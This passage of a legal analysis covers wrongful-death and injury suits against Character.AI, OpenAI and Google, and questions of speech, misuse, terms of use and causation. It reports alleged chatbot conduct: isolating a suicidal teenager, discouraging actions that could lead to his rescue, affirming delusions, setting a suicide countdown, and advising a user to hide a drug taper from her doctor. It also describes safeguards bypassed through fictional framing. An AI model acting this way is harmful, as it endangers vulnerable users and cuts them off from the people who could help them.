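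Judge Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice about what to express. She was less sure this was true when owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what that means. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

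Conway only declined to hold that the output of the company's language models was speech, and the company could have raised the defence again with evidence about how the model works. Some accounts overstate this ruling. Courthouse News, for example, reported that she had said the models "are not speech".

Critics nevertheless thought the judge was wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, called her analysis "cursory" and argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties online, wrote that judges can overlook the human choices behind a chatbot's words, and warned that without protection the government might ban chatbots that criticise it.

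A gap in Conway's reasoning supports them. She let the company rely on the rights of listeners, but tested the output by asking whether a human speaker had chosen to express something. A reader may value an argument whether or not anyone intended it. Barrett's remarks do not fill this gap, because she was discussing the platforms' own rights to speak, and she asked the question about AI without answering it.

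But the critics' answer does not fully support their position. A court could strike down a law against chatbots that criticise the government, because it punishes a viewpoint, and still allow a verdict against a company for not checking children's ages, which does not. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, it would probably defeat most tort claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the strict test for incitement. That seems right for claims that depend on what a chatbot wrote, but it is much less clear for claims about age checks, reporting tools or warnings to parents. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia's lawyers also argued that the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful even if it was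 speech, a question Conway did not have to decide.

The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE supported the request, as did the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which argued that the ruling would deter investment (NetChoice). Conway found such outside briefs unhelpful and declined to accept four of them, according to *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025). A week later she refused permission. She reasoned that the case would continue even if the company won the appeal, and that the appeal judges would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, according to *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (MLex, 2025).

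### What nobody decided

The lawyers who brought the case said that Conway had reached its core issue, whether the model was a defective product that harmed young people in foreseeable ways (Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025)). She identified that issue but did not decide whether the app was defective, whether anyone had been careless, or whether the conversations contributed to Setzer's death. She considered his suicide only when she discussed duty, so she did not rule on whether it was a superseding cause. She also did not rule on Section 230, which the company's motion did not explicitly cite, according to Tech Edition's *Character AI claims First Amendment protection in lawsuit over teen suicide*.

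The judge also made no finding about Setzer's state of mind before April 2023, which would probably have been the main issue at a trial. According to Garcia, his decline and diagnosis both came after he started using the app. The company could have searched his earlier school and medical records for signs of anxiety and argued that he was already troubled and had turned to the app for comfort. Even under the thin-skull rule, Garcia would have had to prove that the conversations made him worse, and his therapist had never considered the app as a cause.

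The chat logs might have helped Garcia. In September 2025 her lawyers described a message that Setzer sent minutes before his death as their most significant evidence so far, and argued that causation was a question for the jury. The public version of their filing omits the text of the message. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to read it because the company claimed it was a trade secret.

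### The settlements of January 2026

In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google had agreed "in principle" to settle Garcia's case and several others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The other families came from states including Colorado, Texas and New York, and some had lost a child to suicide. In another case, a chatbot had allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. In mid-February, Calvert still described the settlements as likely and listed the two founders among the defendants expected to settle.

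The company had already announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce age checks. This suggests that the age limits Garcia wanted were feasible by then, but not that the company had been careless to launch without them.

A settlement creates no precedent because no judge decides the disputed questions, and when its terms are secret, other families cannot use it to estimate what a similar claim is worth. This settlement also removed the most likely route to a binding ruling. After a trial, the losing side could have appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and any ruling there on the First Amendment would have bound federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

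Lawyers elsewhere can still cite Conway's order. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end. The settlement does not show how they will end either, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because it does not want a jury to read a child's last messages.

The families' agreements do not bind public authorities, and the Kentucky Attorney General has brought a separate enforcement action against Character Technologies and its founders. OpenAI was not a party to any of the agreements, so they do not affect the suits against it.

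## Raine v. OpenAI: earlier risk, misuse and terms of use

Character.AI settled before any court examined Sewell Setzer's earlier state of mind. The same question is central to OpenAI's defence in a California suit over the death of Adam Raine, who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI answered that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, had misused it and had broken its terms of use. Only the argument about earlier risk has much chance of defeating the whole case, and only if that risk means ChatGPT made no difference.

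### What the Raines allege

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late fall he was telling it that he felt lonely and empty, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming when his anxiety was bad. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed on October 22, 2025, ChatGPT assured him that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". The Raines allege that from January ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods, and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it.

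ChatGPT's replies about other people may matter as much as its replies about methods. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, whereas it had "seen it all". In late March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In his last days, it allegedly told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter.

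The Raines also accuse OpenAI of loosening its safeguards on purpose. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. On mental health, OpenAI now instructed the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered them in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

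These documents support only part of the accusation. The 2022 guidelines, as quoted in the complaint, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. The 2025 version still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm, so the worst of the alleged replies would have broken OpenAI's own rules. Publishing a new Model Spec also doesn't change a model until the company trains the model to follow it. The Raines would need internal records to show that the revisions affected what Adam read. They could still argue that the design was defective because the model didn't follow the written rules, even if those rules were sound.

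Adam's parents plead strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. They bring these claims on Adam's behalf, as his successors. They also bring a wrongful death claim for their own loss. This distinction matters when OpenAI relies on a contract that only Adam accepted.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the model about several years of risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The model had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. He had also written that people around him ignored him when he reached out to them.

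Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the rules that OpenAI says Adam Raine broke. He needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and he was not allowed to use it for self-harm or bypass its safety measures. Futurism quotes OpenAI as saying that, to the extent that anything "caused" his death, it was at least partly his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had broken the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

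The misuse sentence sounds callous, but lawyers often plead this way in product cases because a defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to raise it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI also fairly objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context, and said that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, an August 2025 commentary that said the alleged facts looked bad for OpenAI, had already noted that the complaint quoted none of the model's attempts to send Adam to a professional or another person. The amended complaint mentions crisis resources but describes them as perfunctory.

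### Already at risk, or not a cause?

Every claim that seeks damages for the death fails if Adam's history shows that he would have died when he did even without ChatGPT. If his history shows only that he was already at risk, the thin-skull rule prevents OpenAI from using that risk as a defence to liability.

Some of the best evidence of earlier risk is in the family's own complaint. Adam allegedly told the model that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and in March he wrote that he had come close many times. The Raines can point out that he had these thoughts for about five years, but the attempts they describe all fall within the last three weeks of his life. OpenAI can reply that depression may worsen in the mid-teens without any chatbot, and that a boy in a deepening crisis might well spend more of the night using one. According to the Raines, OpenAI's systems flagged two or three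 of his messages a week for self-harm in December and more than 20 a week by April, a rise consistent with either explanation.

A jury would not have to choose between Adam's earlier illness and ChatGPT, since an illness and a product can both be substantial factors in the same death. The family can also concede that ChatGPT did not make Adam suicidal and still have a case. In the exchange about leaving a sign in his room, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from doing something that might have led to his rescue. His earlier illness makes that exchange worse for OpenAI because he was in more need of rescue.

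The Raines would have to show that someone would probably have found the sign and that Adam would probably have lived, not just that this might have happened. In *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), a medical case, a California appeal court refused to compensate a patient for losing a less-than-even chance of survival. A jury that put the chance of a successful rescue at 30 percent would have to reject this part of the argument, even if it found the reply shocking.

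The uncontrollable-impulse test in *Tate v. Canonica* is a separate obstacle for the Raines. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes such an impulse more believable but harder to attribute to OpenAI. The Raines could also ask the court to decide whether a deliberate suicide ends liability when the defendant should have foreseen it, a question *Tate* left open. Their case would present that question more clearly than most, because Adam allegedly told the model several times that he intended to kill himself.

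OpenAI seems to be blaming other people, perhaps including the plaintiffs, when it refers to ignored cries for help. If a jury found that those people had been careless, their fault could reduce what OpenAI pays, but it would not excuse OpenAI. What Adam told ChatGPT about his family is weak evidence of what they saw or did. In one exchange, he said that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had not reacted. ChatGPT allegedly treated this as proof that she was not paying attention and assured him, "You're not invisible to me." OpenAI could use his message to criticise his mother, but a jury would also see ChatGPT's reply.

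### What the referrals show

The more than 100 referrals are evidence of care. OpenAI had written rules that called for them, and the model evidently followed those rules often. The referrals also help OpenAI on causation, because a jury may doubt that one more warning would have changed Adam's mind after he had disregarded so many. The Raines can partly answer this, because their failure-to-warn claim depends largely on what Adam's parents would have done, and the referrals went only to Adam.

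The same messages are evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger, because a model that recommends a crisis line is responding to something in the conversation. The Raines also allege that a separate moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation or alerted his parents. *Scott v. Amazon* left open whether a company knows what only its software has processed. OpenAI is badly placed to deny such knowledge, because if its software's referrals count as care by the company, the company should also be treated as knowing what the software detected when it made them.

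However, the moderation system allegedly gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of zero, although the model's reply to his next message acknowledged what he was asking. OpenAI could use the score to argue that it had no warning at the critical moment. The Raines could use it to argue that the system was defective, or that the part of it that detected the danger could not act on it.

Being careful most of the time is also no defence to one careless act. A driver who has stopped at 100 red lights is still liable for running the next. In a blog post published the day the Raines sued, and quoted in the complaint, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages might eventually give an answer that "goes against our safeguards". If most of Adam's referrals came early and the worst replies came late, the 100 referrals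 would be weak evidence of how safe the product was in April.

According to the Raines, GPT-4o scored perfectly on handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but only 73.5 percent in longer conversations. The lower figure comes from a document OpenAI published in August 2025, after Adam's death, so it does not prove what the company knew at the launch. But it suggests that OpenAI could have tested longer conversations before the launch, and that such a test would have found failures.

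Neither side's statistics can replace the transcripts. The Raines stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But the national helpline is called the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so a reply that named it would add to the total. OpenAI's count of referrals does not show how many came in the same message as information ChatGPT was supposed to withhold from him.

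### When misuse is a complete defence

Under California's standard jury instruction on product misuse, No. 1245, the defendant must prove that someone misused the product after it left the defendant's possession, and that the misuse was so extraordinary that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. In *Perez v. VAS S.p.A.* (2010), a case about an industrial machine, a state appeal court likewise treated misuse as a superseding cause only when it is "so highly extraordinary as to be unforeseeable". If the maker should have expected the misuse, the jury may treat it as the user's own fault and reduce the damages, but the misuse does not defeat the claim.

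The California Supreme Court made a similar point about the claim itself in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). An inexperienced operator was hurt while using a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The makers blamed his lack of skill, and the trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was dangerous for its "intended use". The jury found for the makers, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because a product must also be safe for uses its maker did not intend but should have foreseen.

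Adam's conversations were easy to foresee. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should talk to people in mental distress, including that it should stay in the conversation, so the company cannot plausibly say that it did not expect suicidal users. Its ban on self-harm also suggests that it expected them, because companies seldom ban things that they do not expect customers to do. A court would need the wording that applied before Adam died, because the version in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which forbids using its services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation", took effect six months after his death. Either way, a teenager who confides that he is suicidal is not obviously promoting or facilitating anything.

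Instruction 1245 is also written for products that the maker no longer controls. The maker of a loader, for example, cannot see a customer driving it onto a slope. ChatGPT never leaves OpenAI's possession in that sense, because the model runs on computers that the company controls and every message passes through them. Any misuse by Adam took place while OpenAI's software was monitoring his messages.

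OpenAI has a stronger argument that Adam circumvented its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions, and the complaint partly supports this. It describes an exchange in March in which the model responded to a question about methods with crisis resources, then answered the question after Adam wrote that he was "building a character". Novelists do ask such questions, and a developer can reasonably object to being held liable whenever a user gets past its safeguards by lying.

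The Raines reply that the model gave Adam the idea of claiming a fictional purpose. Shortly before he did so, it had allegedly offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and added that it was there for him too if his reasons were personal. OpenAI may answer that asking about a user's purpose is a sensible way to tell a novelist from a person in danger. But according to the complaint, by March 21 the model had received months of messages about Adam's own suicidal thoughts. A careful person who knew that would not have accepted his answer so readily.

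Getting past a chatbot's safeguards with a single sentence about a fictional character is much more like lifting a loose guard off a factory machine than cutting through the guard with a torch. The machine's maker can argue that nobody could have expected a worker to use a torch. But if the guard lifts off with one finger, and workers everywhere remove it because it slows them down, the maker has a design problem. By 2025, developers knew very well that users tried to get around safeguards in this way.

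The fictional framing also cannot explain the last conversation, in which Adam allegedly dropped any pretence and the model thanked him "for being real about it". It is therefore a good argument about some replies in March but a poor one about the replies nearest his death. The argument may serve OpenAI best outside the misuse defence. Under *Barker*, a product can be defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and OpenAI could ask a jury to count the value of frank answers to writers among those benefits.

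### What terms of use can do

OpenAI relies on its terms in two ways. It cites the rules Adam broke, which may help it prove misuse or fault. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited a liability provision about not relying on the model's output. Such a provision can serve as a contract term that limits what a user may claim, or as a warning. Adam's age, the type of claim and who is suing all affect whether it works.

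The simplest problem with relying on the terms of use is Adam's age. Under section 6710 of California's Family Code, a minor can usually disaffirm (cancel) a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, his heirs or personal representative can disaffirm it for him. The Raines could therefore cancel whatever terms Adam accepted when he opened his account. OpenAI's rule on parental consent would not save the contract, because OpenAI itself argues that he never had that consent.

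Minors can sometimes be bound by online terms. In a 2012 case against Facebook, a federal judge in Illinois held some teenagers to a clause about where they could sue, partly because they had kept using the site and could not keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. That reason may not apply to a user who has died, since they are no longer receiving any benefits.

Hyperdimensional predicted that the *Raine* judge might invalidate the liability shield in OpenAI's terms, with uncertain results for the whole software industry. For Adam's claims, that would require almost no new law. The California Supreme Court held in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) that strict liability comes from tort law, not contract, and it refused to let a manufacturer "define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products". A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company*,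 the court held that a dealer's contract limiting its responsibility to a buyer had no effect on strict liability for his injuries. If ChatGPT is a product, a disclaimer does not remove strict liability, even when the user is an adult.

Contracts have more force against claims of ordinary negligence. An adult in California can agree in advance not to sue over someone's future carelessness, as gym members and scuba students regularly do. The wording has to be clear, and a rule against self-harm or a reminder that answers may be wrong is not clearly a promise not to sue. Courts also refuse to enforce such releases for services of great public importance. The leading case, *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), concerned a hospital that made patients sign a release before it would admit them. A chatbot subscription seems closer to a gym membership than to hospital care, at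 least until a company presents the chatbot as a source of care.

Even a valid release does not excuse every kind of misconduct. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code also forbids contracts that excuse fraud or wilful injury. The Raines accuse OpenAI of consciously disregarding the safety of minors. If they proved that, a release would probably not protect the company.

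The parents also have their own claim for wrongful death, and they did not agree to any terms. In California that claim belongs to the relatives, so the person who died cannot sign it away, but a release he signed can still defeat it indirectly. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a 19-year-old signed a release before a scuba class and then drowned. The appeal court accepted that he could not give up his parents' claim, but held that by taking on the risk himself he had relieved the instructors of their duty to him, which left his parents with no negligence to sue over. Adam was 16, and his parents can cancel the contract that would have had this effect.

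OpenAI could argue instead that Adam accepted the risk by his conduct. Since *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a touch football case, California has recognised two kinds of implied assumption of risk. Where a danger is inherent in an activity, as collisions are in football, other participants have no duty to remove it, and the claim fails. Where the defendant did have a duty and the injured person knowingly ran the risk, his choice only counts towards his share of the fault. Encouragement to hide a suicide plan is not an inherent part of homework help. Adam may have understood the danger of what he was planning, but that is different from understanding that the product might make him more likely to do it.

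Adam's age matters again because California compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience. In *Bunch v. Hoffinger Industries* (2004), an 11-year-old dived into a shallow above-ground pool and was paralysed. The company argued that her recklessness was the real cause, but an appeal court upheld the verdict for her. A 16-year-old should know more than an 11-year-old, so a jury might well assign Adam some fault, though his state of mind would make many jurors reluctant to do so.

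The terms can still serve as evidence that OpenAI told users what it did not allow, though in a document that few people read. The rule on parental consent is especially weak, since the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age and that he was paying for a monthly subscription. A company that knows a user is 16 and keeps serving him gains little from such a rule. After the suit, OpenAI introduced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts. California does not admit evidence of later improvements to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction does not apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore use the new controls to argue that a safer design had been possible all along.

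Terms of use may matter more in the suits brought by adults, who, unlike minors, cannot cancel a contract on the basis of age. An adult who was ill when he signed up may still be able to rescind under section 39 of the Civil Code, which covers people of unsound mind. But the test is his condition when he agreed, so a man who opened his account in good health and became delusional a year later would probably still be bound.

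### The coordinated cases

On February 3, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits, including *Raine*, from four California counties as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts related cases before one judge so that the same witnesses do not testify repeatedly and judges in different counties do not issue conflicting rulings. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing in Connecticut.

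The lawyers for seven of the plaintiffs had asked for coordination in November 2025. Their motion described those seven cases and *Raine*:

| User | Age | Alleged harm | Criminal statutes cited to prove negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death | None |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | Aiding suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | Aiding suicide; manslaughter |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the motion gives both) | Death | Aiding suicide |
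| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | None |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | None |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | None |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death | Aiding suicide |

All eight complaints plead strict liability and negligence for both design and failure to warn, along with unfair business practices. The Raines cite the statute on aiding suicide in their claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The other four cases in the group are *First County Bank*, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*.

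The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a June 2026 post on a law professors' blog, rightly calls the motion a partisan presentation. The motion attributes all eight harms, including Adam's death, to "AI-related delusional disorder", although the Raines' complaint describes despair and dependence and never alleges that he was delusional. Accepting that label would help OpenAI, because the family would then have to prove an illness that the chat excerpts do not show.

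The motion argues that the cases belong together because they concern the same model, the same company and the same design choices. One judge can sensibly decide some questions for everyone, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether Section 230 protects OpenAI from liability for what its model writes. But earlier risk is different for each user. The case of a 16-year-old who had been suicidal since childhood and that of a 48-year-old with delusions need different experts and medical records, and the answer in one does not help to decide the other.

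Coordination does not require a joint trial. The lawyers relied on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), in which an appeal court favoured coordinating about 600 breast implant suits even though the implants, manufacturers and injuries differed. The lawyers also expected both sides to challenge each other's experts on causation before any trial. A ruling that excluded all expert evidence that a chatbot can worsen a mental illness, for instance, could decide several cases at once.

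Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to run them. The pause covered challenges to the complaints and motions about evidence, but the two sides still had to negotiate over outstanding document requests. His order set no trial date and did not address whether Adam's history, his alleged misuse or the terms of use were valid defences.

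## The Gavalas, Lines and Wan suits: proving cause when the user was already ill

Each plaintiff in the coordinated California cases must still prove what the chatbot did to one particular person. Three suits filed in 2026 by or for adults show how much that proof depends on the user's prior health. Jonathan Gavalas had no known mental illness, Michael Lines had bipolar disorder, and Bowen Wan had epilepsy. A diagnosis makes it easier to believe that a chatbot could harm someone like the user, but it usually makes it harder to prove that the chatbot did, because the illness alone might have caused the same harm. Wan's parents may largely avoid this difficulty in proving cause.

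### Gavalas: no known illness

Gavalas, 36, helped run his father's debt-relief business in Florida. He began using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans, and told it about trouble with his estranged wife. According to the complaint, its tone changed once he started speaking to it aloud. Gemini called him its husband, claimed to be conscious, and sent him on armed "missions" near Miami airport to obtain a body for it. Nobody was hurt on these missions. It then allegedly told him that he could join it only by leaving his body, and set a countdown. He wrote several times that he was afraid to die. He died by suicide on October 2, about two months after he first used it.

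Gavalas's father sued Google for negligence and defective design in federal court in San Jose on March 4, 2026. Google said in a statement, quoted in CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". The transcripts partly support this. To Vima's *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes several occasions when Gemini reminded Gavalas that it was a language model engaged in role play, and others when it tried to end the conversation, but the story resumed each time. As of April 2026, Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

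Gavalas may have been predisposed to mental illness even though he had no documented history of it. Google will presumably look for earlier symptoms, and could argue that the end of a marriage can bring on a first breakdown on its own. Under *Steinhauser*, the estate has to prove only that the conversations precipitated an illness he might otherwise have escaped, not that he was perfectly healthy beforehand. His father's complaint allows for a predisposition by calling him a "vulnerable user", a phrase that Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) quotes.

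### Lines: a diagnosis the chatbot knew about

Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for questions about weightlifting, food and the stock market. Doctors diagnosed him with bipolar I disorder in 2024, and that autumn he told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. He had also suffered a brain injury in an assault about ten years earlier, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Ars Technica's reporting.

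In February 2025, during a manic episode, he quarrelled with an airline's staff, who had him forcibly removed from the plane. When he described this to ChatGPT, it allegedly treated the incident as a spiritual calling. Over the next weeks he came to believe that he was Jesus, and then that ChatGPT was God and would appear to him in person. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged both beliefs. It never appeared, and he was soon using it almost constantly and losing sleep. He attempted suicide on March 28, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reports that when he told ChatGPT what he had done, it allegedly replied that he was "in control of the next step". He spent nearly two weeks in hospital. Days after the attempt, ChatGPT allegedly asked whether he wanted to "go dark for real this time".

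Lines sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on July 1, 2026. OpenAI replied publicly that its models encourage people to seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). InternetUA's summary partly supports this, describing some conversations in which ChatGPT advised professional help and others in which it kept confirming the delusion. No ruling had been reported by early December.

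Lines was manic on the plane before ChatGPT gave the incident any meaning, so he can hardly argue that ChatGPT caused the episode, and he does not seem to. In his statement he wrote that the AI "exacerbated my mental health episode". In California, a plaintiff whose existing illness became worse recovers only for the worsening. But if Lines would have come through the episode without an attempt, the worsening includes the attempt and all the injuries that followed from it.

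Lines's lawyers also cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that in late April 2025 about an update it had released that month, several weeks after Lines was in hospital, so he would have to show that the version he used had the same fault.

### Wan: the nearest to a thin skull

Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon, took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. After Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and wanted to speak more fluently in interviews. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), her parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on January 16, 2026. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention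 the plan at her January 29 doctor's appointment, and afterwards praised her for refusing a blood test that would have measured the drug.

She died on or about February 12, roughly two days after the plan would have ended. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her lamotrigine level was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

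Wan's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on October 27, 2026, with eight claims including negligence, product liability and wrongful death. They also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after she probably died. The retirement doesn't excuse earlier harm, but it may weaken her parents' request for a court order changing how ChatGPT gives medical advice.

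The Wan suit is the chatbot suit most like the old thin-skull cases. Wan's epilepsy was a physical condition, like the damage alcohol had done to the man in *McCahill*, and her parents say the medicine was keeping her alive. Nobody alleges suicide, so OpenAI cannot use the suicide rule, and because Wan died, the restrictions on purely emotional harm do not apply.

The rule would also matter here. The predictable danger of taking someone off an epilepsy drug is a seizure, which most people survive. If jurors find that ChatGPT's advice was careless because of that danger, OpenAI is liable even though the outcome was rarer and much worse, just as the employer in *Smith v. Leech Brain* was liable for a cancer that began with a burn.

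Wan's parents have an easier case than Cynthia Steinhauser did in one respect. The Hertz driver knew nothing about her, but anyone who asks for a plan to stop an epilepsy drug reveals the epilepsy, or at least strongly suggests it.

The parents still have to prove that stopping the drug killed her and that ChatGPT caused her to stop. On the first point, people who take their medicine as prescribed also die of SUDEP, though the low drug level and the timing both favour the parents. On the second, she had her own reason for wanting to stop, and OpenAI can argue that she would have done so anyway.

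The speed of the plan is weaker evidence than it seems, because 25 days is longer than the two-week minimum on the drug's federally approved label. The alleged advice about the doctor matters more. On January 29, thirteen days into the plan, she was with a doctor who could have stopped it, and a blood test might have exposed it even if she had said nothing. Her choice to keep quiet may reduce the damages, but ChatGPT would still have contributed to that choice if the allegation is true.

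### General and specific causation

In suits over drugs and chemicals, lawyers divide factual cause into two questions, and they will probably do the same in the chatbot cases. General causation is whether a product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it caused this plaintiff's harm. The plaintiff normally needs expert evidence on both, and if the judge excludes that evidence, the claim can end at summary judgment.

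| User | General causation | Specific causation | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas | Can a chatbot bring on delusions in someone with no known illness? | Would he have become deluded and died without Gemini? | A first breakdown, set off by the end of his marriage |
| Lines | Can a chatbot make mania worse? | Would that episode have led to the same attempt? | Bipolar disorder taking its usual course |
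| Wan | Can stopping lamotrigine lead to a fatal seizure? | Would she have stopped it, and died, without the plan? | Her own decision, or a death that treatment would not have prevented |

Wan's parents can rely on ordinary medical evidence to prove general causation. The drug's label warns that stopping it abruptly may make seizures more frequent, so they need not show that chatbots have any unusual power over the mind. Lines can cite the *Lancet Psychiatry* review's evidence on people already vulnerable to psychosis. Gavalas's father has the hardest task, because that review found no established link for anyone else. If Google's lawyers found that Gavalas had a history of mild paranoia in his twenties, they would have a rival cause, but they would also have placed him in the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

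How strong does evidence about groups have to be? In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), a suit over birth defects and a morning-sickness drug, the Ninth Circuit read California law as requiring proof that the drug had more than doubled the risk. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people develop a certain illness without a product and 15 in 100,000 develop it with the product. Of every 15 users who fall ill, 10 would have done so anyway, so the chance that the product caused any one user's illness is

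(15 − 10) / 15 = 1/3

which is less than even. The chance passes one half only when the rate among users passes 20.

A plaintiff can supplement this average with evidence about himself. A man whose chatbot spent weeks agreeing that he was Jesus had a different exposure from a man who used it for recipes, and a study that counts both as "users" may miss a large effect on a few people. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a California appeal court held that an expert could attribute a man's bladder cancer to a diabetes drug without excluding every other conceivable cause. But that expert had studies of patients that already linked the drug to the disease.

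### What the research can prove

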